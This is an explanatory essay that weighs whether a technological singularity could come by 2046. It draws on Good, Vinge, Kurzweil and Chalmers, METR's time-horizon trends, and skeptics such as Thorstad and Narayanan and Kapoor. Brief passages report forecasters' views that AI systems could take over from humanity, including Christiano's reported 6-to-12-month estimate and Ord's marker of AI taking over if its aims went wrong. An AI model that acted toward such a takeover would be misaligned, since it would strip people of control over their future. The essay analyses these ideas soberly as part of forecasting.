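# Whether a technological singularity could come within two decades, and how to reason when its date is unknown

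## What a singularity would be, and what "within two decades" asks

A technological singularity is a hypothetical acceleration of technological progress so fast that human institutions could not follow it or foresee where it leads. Most people who now expect one expect it to come from artificial intelligence. AI systems would take over designing AI systems, each generation would build a better successor sooner than the last, and advances that used to take years would take months or less. This proposed mechanism is called an intelligence explosion. If it ran its course, it would produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether any of this will happen, and those who think it will happen disagree about whether it will come within a few years, within a lifetime or later. Some of the disagreement about dates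 is real, but a good part of it comes from people using the word "singularity" for several different things.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism before it was called a singularity. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

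The argument does not rely on a trend line or a claim about hardware. But even if a machine were better than any human at design, its next improvement could still take more work than the last. Good's definition leaves open whether the designers' skill would grow faster than the difficulty of the job.

The word "singularity" came from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used it in a 1983 opinion piece and spread it with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. For Vinge, the essence of a singularity was the creation of minds greater than human ones. These might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people joining themselves closely to computers, or from biologists improving the brain. Vinge compared the change to the arrival of humans among the animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural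 selection lets them, whereas people can try things out in their heads, thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would surpass humans roughly as humans surpassed the animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded". Vinge saw this effect first among science fiction writers, whose most careful extrapolations kept ending at "an opaque wall across the future".

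The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his idea of the singularity on the history of technology. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that the pace of change keeps rising because each generation of tools helps to build the next. People miss this because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He identified the singularity with the steep part of that curve, which would seem "a rupture in the fabric of human history" to anyone with an unenhanced brain. Mathematically, the curve has no break and the growth rates stay finite, so *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as "a future period" rather than an instant. Kurzweil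 also expected people to keep up by merging with their machines, which is one reason the two men differ on how much anyone can know about what comes after the singularity.

### Three ideas under one name

Writers often conflate these accounts, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kurzweil's idea, accelerating change, is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Vinge's idea, the event horizon, is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future strange and different in kind. Good's idea, the intelligence explosion, is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop.

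The modest versions of these claims support one another, but the bold versions do not. In the bold version of accelerating change, the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. In the bold version of the event horizon, nobody can predict anything after superhuman minds arrive, just as you can't know where a chess computer will move unless you play as well as it does. In the bold version of the intelligence explosion, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a chain reaction, and progress no longer follows the old curve. So someone who extends today's hardware trend through the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the world of 2099 contradicts the bold versions of the other two claims. Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people combined the three, and doing so does make forecasts hard to compare.

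The word "singularity" also has a strict mathematical sense, in which a quantity reaches infinity at a definite time. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the standard illustration in *The Singularity*. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so in this model infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules out the infinity, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field expects it. He treats the infinite point as a sign that the model must stop fitting the world some time earlier. The model could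 still fit for a while before then, and capability might grow enormously even if that period were short.

Chalmers takes Good's loop as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not anything goes to infinity. In this report, the word likewise means the acceleration that an intelligence explosion would produce, unless the text says otherwise. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, but he described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. That may be a fair description of accelerating change, but someone could accept it without believing that AI now improves AI in ever-shorter rounds.

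### A ladder of milestones

Forecasters now date each step toward a singularity separately. The most detailed set of steps is in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model that a small group of forecasters built to estimate when AI will reach given levels of ability.

Its lowest rung is automated coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts this rung as reached when a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher is a higher rung, an AI that can do all of AI research and development by itself. The difference between the two is mostly what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. An automated coder makes experiments quicker to run, but a superhuman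 researcher also decides which ones are worth running, so the loop no longer needs people.

The next stage is superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that outdoes the best humans at nearly every kind of mental work, by twice the margin by which those humans outdo a typical professional. How long it would take to get from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence is uncertain. In the group's simulations it sometimes takes months, and sometimes the intelligence explosion stalls and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

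The top rung is a transformed world, which describes society more than AI. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI, Ord offers some marks of it: AI could take over from humanity if its aims went wrong, or it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. A reader objected that these could happen years apart and that each is vague. Ord granted both points but defended the vagueness. A precise threshold, such as the year in which AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, would make the forecast depend on the last 1% of jobs, which don't affect anyone's plans. Ord compares the rungs to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly pack ropes for before they start climbing, even though they can't say at which step they enter it.

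Chalmers had used a simpler sequence of levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Ranking AI this way assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured on one scale. The test for automated coding avoids that assumption because it is based on whom a company would sooner do without, but its result depends on what companies happen to need.

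The rungs matter because people who seem to disagree about dates may be talking about different rungs. Suppose Anna says that "AGI", the usual shorthand for human-level artificial general intelligence, will arrive in 2030, and Ben says 2036, but Anna means automated coding and Ben means superintelligence. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years at 60%, which leaves 40% for taking longer or never getting there. Anna and Ben could both hold that view, agree about everything else, and still argue over a six-year gap that comes only from using "AGI" to mean different things.

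In the discussion under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster gave an earlier date than Lifland for automated coding but a later one for AI that matches top experts in every field. Which of them expects AI sooner depends on the milestone. Wording can change a forecast by far more than opinion does. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, gave a median date of 2047 on one definition of human-level AI and 2116 on another.

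### What "feasible" can mean

The window runs from December 2026 to the end of 2046. A singularity falls inside it only if the runaway progress itself happens by then. An automated coder in 2030 followed by decades of ordinary progress would not count. A superintelligence that arrived in steps slow enough for laws, firms and schools to adjust to each one would not count either.

Asking whether this is "feasible" runs together four claims, and evidence for a weaker one often passes for evidence for a stronger.

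The weakest claim is that a singularity is possible in principle. Part of Chalmers's case is that the brain is a machine, that a close enough simulation of it would behave as it does, and that human-level AI is therefore possible. He adds that nothing suggests human brains are near the limit of what physics allows. Some philosophers reject the first or second step. Even if every step is correct, the argument doesn't show whether a singularity will come by 2046. Chalmers's own time frame was "within centuries".

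A stronger claim is that a singularity is achievable by 2046, meaning it could happen by then if the people involved moved as fast as the technology permits. Many published forecasts are about this claim. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that its forecasters had been unclear on this point, and that their dates now assume nobody slows development down. On that assumption, one of them gives a 60% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

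The claim that a singularity is likely by 2046 has to allow for everything that might get in the way, including what Chalmers calls defeaters: disasters, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent it. Allowing for these obstacles can change the answer. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a singularity arrives by 2046 if nothing obstructs it, and assume for simplicity that any obstruction would delay it past 2046. With a 20% chance of obstruction, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. With a 40% chance of obstruction, it falls to 42%, so a singularity by 2046 becomes unlikely even though the person's view of the technology hasn't changed.

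The strongest claim is that one can predict the year of a singularity, and hardly any serious forecaster makes it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) states that "we certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year." Someone can think a singularity by 2046 is very likely and still have almost no idea which year it would happen.

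### Credences and timelines

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a person's whole spread of credence over the dates when a stated milestone might arrive, including a share for "never". Any single year a person quotes summarizes that spread. It might be the median, which is the date by which the credence reaches 50%, or the mode, which is the single most likely year.

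In a symmetrical spread the two coincide. Timelines for AI are rarely symmetrical, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could be delayed for a very long time. Here is an invented timeline for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Arrival | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 12% | 27% |
| 2030 | 9% | 36% |
| 2031 | 8% | 44% |
| 2032 | 6% | 50% |
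| 2033–2046 | 25% | 75% |
| After 2046, or never | 25% | 100% |

The most likely year is 2029, and the median is the end of 2032. Someone with this timeline can say "probably by 2046" with 75% credence, and can also say that 2029, their best single guess, has an 88% chance of being wrong. These statements all follow from the same beliefs, but a headline writer could get three different stories out of them.

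Published timelines are lopsided in the same way, often more so. In December 2025, Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085, which puts his median five years after the first date and more than fifty before the last. Ord's *Broad Timelines* divides the timeline of Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo by American presidential terms, giving transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% at any later time. Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, yet he leaves about a one-in-four chance that it won't arrive within those three terms.

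Mixing up the mode and the median has led to misleading news coverage. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and set it in the year its lead author, Kokotajlo, then considered most likely. When the group released a new model, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers reported a large delay. The group pointed out that they had compared the old mode with a new figure calculated from median settings. Comparing medians, Kokotajlo's estimate for AI that matches top experts had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, which is a real change but a smaller one than readers were led to believe. The choice of year added to the confusion, since few readers of a story called *AI 2027* will guess that the group thought a later date more likely than not.

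In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Michael Nielsen tried to find the lowest and highest probabilities a reasonable person could give. He split the event into three steps: human-level AI within a century, then rapid self-improvement, then a transformed world. The probability of all three is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the second. Nielsen thought nobody understands minds or machines well enough to justify a probability below 10% or above 90% for either of the first two steps, or outside 20% to 90% for the last. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives just over 70%.

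A commenter pointed out that the range depends partly on how the event is divided into steps. If the last step is split in two and each half is given the same 20% to 90%, the lower bound drops from one in 500 to one in 2,500, though nobody has learned anything new. This objection weakens the particular numbers more than it weakens Nielsen's warning against extreme confidence. The range also covers a century, which allows much more time for a singularity than twenty years does.

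People who have looked at much the same evidence disagree about whether a singularity will come by the end of 2046. Some think it more likely than not, because AI is already taking over the work that produces better AI. Others think it unlikely, or expect AI to change the world slowly enough for institutions to keep pace. Still others suspend judgment because they think the evidence does not justify asserting either that it will come by then or that it will not.

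## The view that it is likely within two decades

People who expect a singularity by 2046 usually combine a philosophical argument with measurements. The argument is that human-level AI is possible and that better AI will follow once it exists, but it doesn't include a date. The dates come from the measurements, which track what AI systems can do from month to month. These dates apply only to the kinds of task that people have managed to measure.

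### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's 2010 argument has three premises: human-level AI will arrive, AI beyond any human will follow soon after, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters".

The first premise rests partly on the claim that a machine could simulate a brain, and partly on an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Someone could reply that evolution had extraordinary luck, or needed a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers acknowledges these replies but still thinks that, on balance, the considerations favor the premise. Some philosophers object that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets that objection aside by measuring intelligence through behavior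 alone, since a machine that acted superintelligently would change the world whether or not it was conscious.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't give parents smarter children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, since past a certain point, improving the simulation only makes it a closer copy of the same brain. Machine learning is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. To reject the premise, someone would have to think that humans are already near the limit of intelligence, or that our ability to build minds happens to stop exactly at our own level. This premise is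 now the easiest of the three to defend, because AI companies build their models by machine learning and replace them with better ones every few months.

The third premise, Good's feedback loop, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence a hundredfold. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total never gets much past 21%. Chalmers considers this kind of failure perhaps the most promising argument for an opponent. He also points out that the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. It could also apply to a specific ability such as programming instead of intelligence as a whole, if better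 programs could write better programs and the other abilities people care about improved along with it.

The condition about defeaters makes the conclusion weaker than it looks. Chalmers counts as a defeater only what stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. If he counted everything that could prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be true by definition. The distinction is still blurry, because he admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of the ability itself. If the chips run out, people could therefore disagree about whether the argument was right.

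Chalmers did not think a singularity was likely within a few decades. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, because the main bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. People who expect a singularity by 2046 can accept nearly all of his argument and reply that researchers have since found algorithms that work. Their evidence for this is mostly trends.

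### The time-horizon trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task several times. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long the task takes the professionals. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

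In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). The 50-minute and 27-hour figures alone give a doubling time of about four months, but the comparison is rough because they come from different sets of tasks.

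METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work alone, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its time horizon. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so AI should be compared with a contractor on the first day rather than an employee who knows the project.

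The main limitation is that most of the tasks come with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, while most work has neither. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of METR's newer tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

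The numbers for the best models are also imprecise. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. That month Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February Claude Opus 4.6 got a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because of that result, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her guess, although the new tasks make it hard to say how close.

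The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the reanalysis did not test.

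### Extending the line

Suppose that automating AI research requires a model with a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 27), or about 6.2, doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take a little over 22 months and finish in the autumn of 2028.

That date assumes that the doubling time stays the same and that skill at METR's tasks carries over to research. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. METR itself expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. So suppose that the true time horizon for research is a hundred times shorter, about 16 minutes, and that the doubling time could also be longer:

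| Doubling time | Starting from 27 hours | Starting from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest figure) | autumn 2028 | autumn 2030 |
| 7 months (the 2019–2025 figure) | mid-2030 | spring 2034 |
| 18 months (five times slower than now) | early 2036 | early 2046 |

Even the bottom right-hand date falls inside the two-decade window, which is probably the best argument the trend provides. If METR's tasks were a hundred times too easy and progress slowed to a fifth of its present rate, the trend line would still reach year-long projects before the end of 2046.

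The dates in the table also depend on assumptions it doesn't list. Success half the time has to be good enough, companies have to be able to keep paying for the growth, governments have to let them, and the line can't level off. METR found that steady doubling fit the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks the same as steady doubling, so the good fit is no evidence about where a ceiling might be. None of these dates is for a singularity, because an AI that could do a year-long research project might still find each improvement harder than the last, a question that Chalmers's third premise leaves open.

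### Research ability

Since a singularity requires AI to take over research as well as coding, its proponents look for evidence that models can decide which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this separately from coding. In each of their eight tasks, the tested model describes an experiment in words, a second AI that is the same in every test writes and runs the code, and the tested model reads the results and chooses what to try next. The tasks are secret, but a published example, not used in the study, is to select the tenth of a large pool of raw web text in nine languages that is best for training a small language model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one AI chip.

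Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same conditions as the models. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it could match the best expert's 40 hours of work in about 17 hours of computing. The estimate is loose because there were only eight tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

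If models improve this quickly at choosing experiments, a shortage of chips would hold back automated research less than people had assumed, because each hour of computing would yield more. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

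Other results in the same study point to slower progress. The quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing a model used to get them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So models now reach an expert's result much sooner than they did, but the best result they can reach is improving no faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human submissions contained none either, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip is too little for anyone to invent something.

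The tasks also specify exactly what the researcher should aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They did not test whether models can pick a problem worth working on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come closer in *TASTE*. They showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers agree with them about 77% of the time.

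### Who holds the view, and what they date

In November 2026, several well-known people gave early dates after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before. Their dates are for different events.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. That is about the level in Chalmers's first premise and much weaker than superintelligence, so someone could agree with Legg's estimate and still think a singularity is a century away.

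Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a survey of how people's predicted dates had changed, reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence is the end point of Chalmers's argument, so if Patel is right, all three premises come true within about four years.

Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead OpenAI's work on the subject, thinks AI is on pace for very rapid progress very soon, and that AIs could take over from humanity within 6 to 12 months. Christiano does not claim that a takeover in that time is more likely than not, but he wants companies to pause until they are much better at controlling and securing their systems.

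Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people have overreacted and now expect superintelligence in 2027.

These forecasts are not independent. Christiano discussed his on Patel's podcast, and Mowshowitz describes many of the changes as reactions to the same METR report. If four people move their dates forward after reading the same report, their forecasts add little evidence beyond the report itself.

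### Why twenty years is an easier claim than three

All of these forecasters could be wrong about the next few years and still be right that a singularity will come by the end of 2046. A singularity by the end of 2029 is also a singularity by the end of 2046, so nobody can consistently give the longer window a lower probability. The longer window's probability should be higher by whatever chance the forecaster gives to a singularity first arriving between 2030 and 2046.

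In the simplest case, a singularity has the same chance of beginning each year if it hasn't already begun. At 5% a year, the chance is 14% over three years and 64% over twenty. For a singularity to be more likely than not, the annual chance must be almost 21% over three years or about 3.4% over twenty.

The longer window also leaves room for delays. If governments stopped AI development for five years starting in 2027, a forecast for 2029 would almost certainly fail, while a forecast for 2046 would still have about fifteen years to come true. A recession, a chip shortage, or a method that stops working until researchers find another would also do more harm to the shorter forecast. In the table above, an error by a factor of a hundred moves the first row by two years, which is enough to ruin a three-year forecast but makes hardly any difference to a twenty-year one.

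Extra time helps, however, only if time can remove the obstacle. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Chalmers's proportionality thesis is false, so that each round of improvement yields less than the one before and the loop dies out no matter when it starts. The 64% then applies only to the remaining 60% of cases, so the overall chance of a singularity by 2046 is about 38%. Someone with these numbers could expect AI to match human researchers well before 2046 and still think a singularity by then is unlikely.

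## The view that it is unlikely or will be slow

People doubt that a singularity will come by 2046 for two separate reasons. Some think AI's improvement of itself will not keep accelerating, because each improvement will take more work than the last. Others expect AI to change almost everything, but over decades, because people need that long to reorganize their work around a new technology. Someone can accept one claim and reject the other. AI could replace most office work by 2046, one occupation at a time, without improving itself faster and faster. Or AI research could speed up enormously inside a few companies while hospitals and courts changed little.

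### Thorstad on runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in detail that the loop will not run away. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts the growth that proponents expect afterwards. He takes the hypothesis to require AI that is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and ordinary growth takes a long time to produce that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. So most proponents assume that the growth rate keeps rising. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

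A singularity would also require rapid growth to last. World population grew very fast for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model extrapolated that growth to an infinite population in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites instead shows population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

AI may level off too, because good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept chips improving on schedule only by putting in far more people and money. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would have the same trouble,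 since the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

But falling productivity doesn't by itself mean that progress slows, because in Good's loop each improvement also adds to the research effort. Thorstad's own figures for chips illustrate this. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, while the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice the power had meant twice the effort, the effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty and progress would have sped up. Whether AI software behaves like this depends on the returns to research, which people have tried to measure. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already allow for diminishing productivity.

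He argues that bottlenecks will limit the speedup, because a process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes almost instant and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. For AI, the last tenth might be mining materials, building chip factories or generating electricity. But a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one, and most institutions would find it very hard to keep up. A bottleneck would have to hold up much more of the work to keep change manageable. If it held up half the work, the whole process could run at most twice as fast.

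Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes the chips overheat. These limits apply to hardware, but better software can get more out of the same chips. Thorstad suggests that algorithms may also be close to the best possible, but he offers little evidence for this.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modeling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. He invited opponents to name a measure that does grow exponentially and wrote that nobody had given a plausible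 one.

METR published its time horizons less than a year later, and they weaken this part of Thorstad's case more than any other. The result also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad could fairly reply that hours of human work are no more a natural unit of intelligence than chess points are. The loop depends on growing skill at AI research, which neither scale measures directly.

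Thorstad's case is strongest against very large increases. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it may need much less than a thousandfold increase, so someone could agree with Thorstad about an increase of that size and still expect superintelligence by 2046.

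In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad still argues for working on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism instead of speculative scenarios.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be large but gradual. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They separate four things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organizing firms.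 They expect the effects on society to take decades even if AI speeds up invention without limit, so their argument doesn't depend on Thorstad's.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The large gains came when owners rebuilt whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

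Progress is even slower in dangerous work. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The program AlphaZero learned games in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades to go through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

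Their figures on AI use are now old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson agrees with them about AI's effect on jobs so far. American unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was average, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had looked easy to automate.

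An intelligence explosion, however, needs very few adopters. The companies that build AI already use it for their own research, and they don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it. The comparison with electricity is also weak in one respect, because people had to work out how to redesign factories around electricity, while a superintelligence might work out the redesign itself or help someone start a new firm that never had the old layout. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that a lot of valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people and organizations, such as drug trials, and that societies limit how fast anyone can run those. That seems right about medicine and economic policy, but it is much less convincing about software, where an AI can run most of its experiments on a computer.

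The dispute over whether AI research will keep depending on people is more evenly balanced. In September 2026 Narayanan commented on a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its work AI now does. He pointed out that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. He expects research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the necessary but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas.

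The precedent is a good reason not to treat 100% AI-written code as the start of an explosion. But it supports the skeptic only as long as AI can't do the work between tasks, which a superhuman AI researcher could do by definition. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously enough to propose regulating a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people. He thinks this is probably a better target than the amount of computing power a company uses. But he doubts that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the remaining bottlenecks are outside the AI companies.

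METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, which is some evidence that AI has already sped up research. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly. If it is correct, it counts against Narayanan's expectation that handing tasks to AI would make little difference to the pace of progress, but one doubling is still far from a runaway loop.

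Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society come mostly from different philosophies of technological change, and only secondarily from facts about the technology. For example, people will expect decades of adjustment if they think of AI as the next electricity, but not if they think of it as a new kind of worker. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035. But she thinks that is the wrong question, because AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

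### Resilience as policy

Narayanan and Kapoor give this advice because they doubt that governments can find out in time which kind of future they face. A measure that protects against one future can make the other worse. Keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, doing so concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed to the same flaws. Open models, which anyone can download and run, reduce those risks but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

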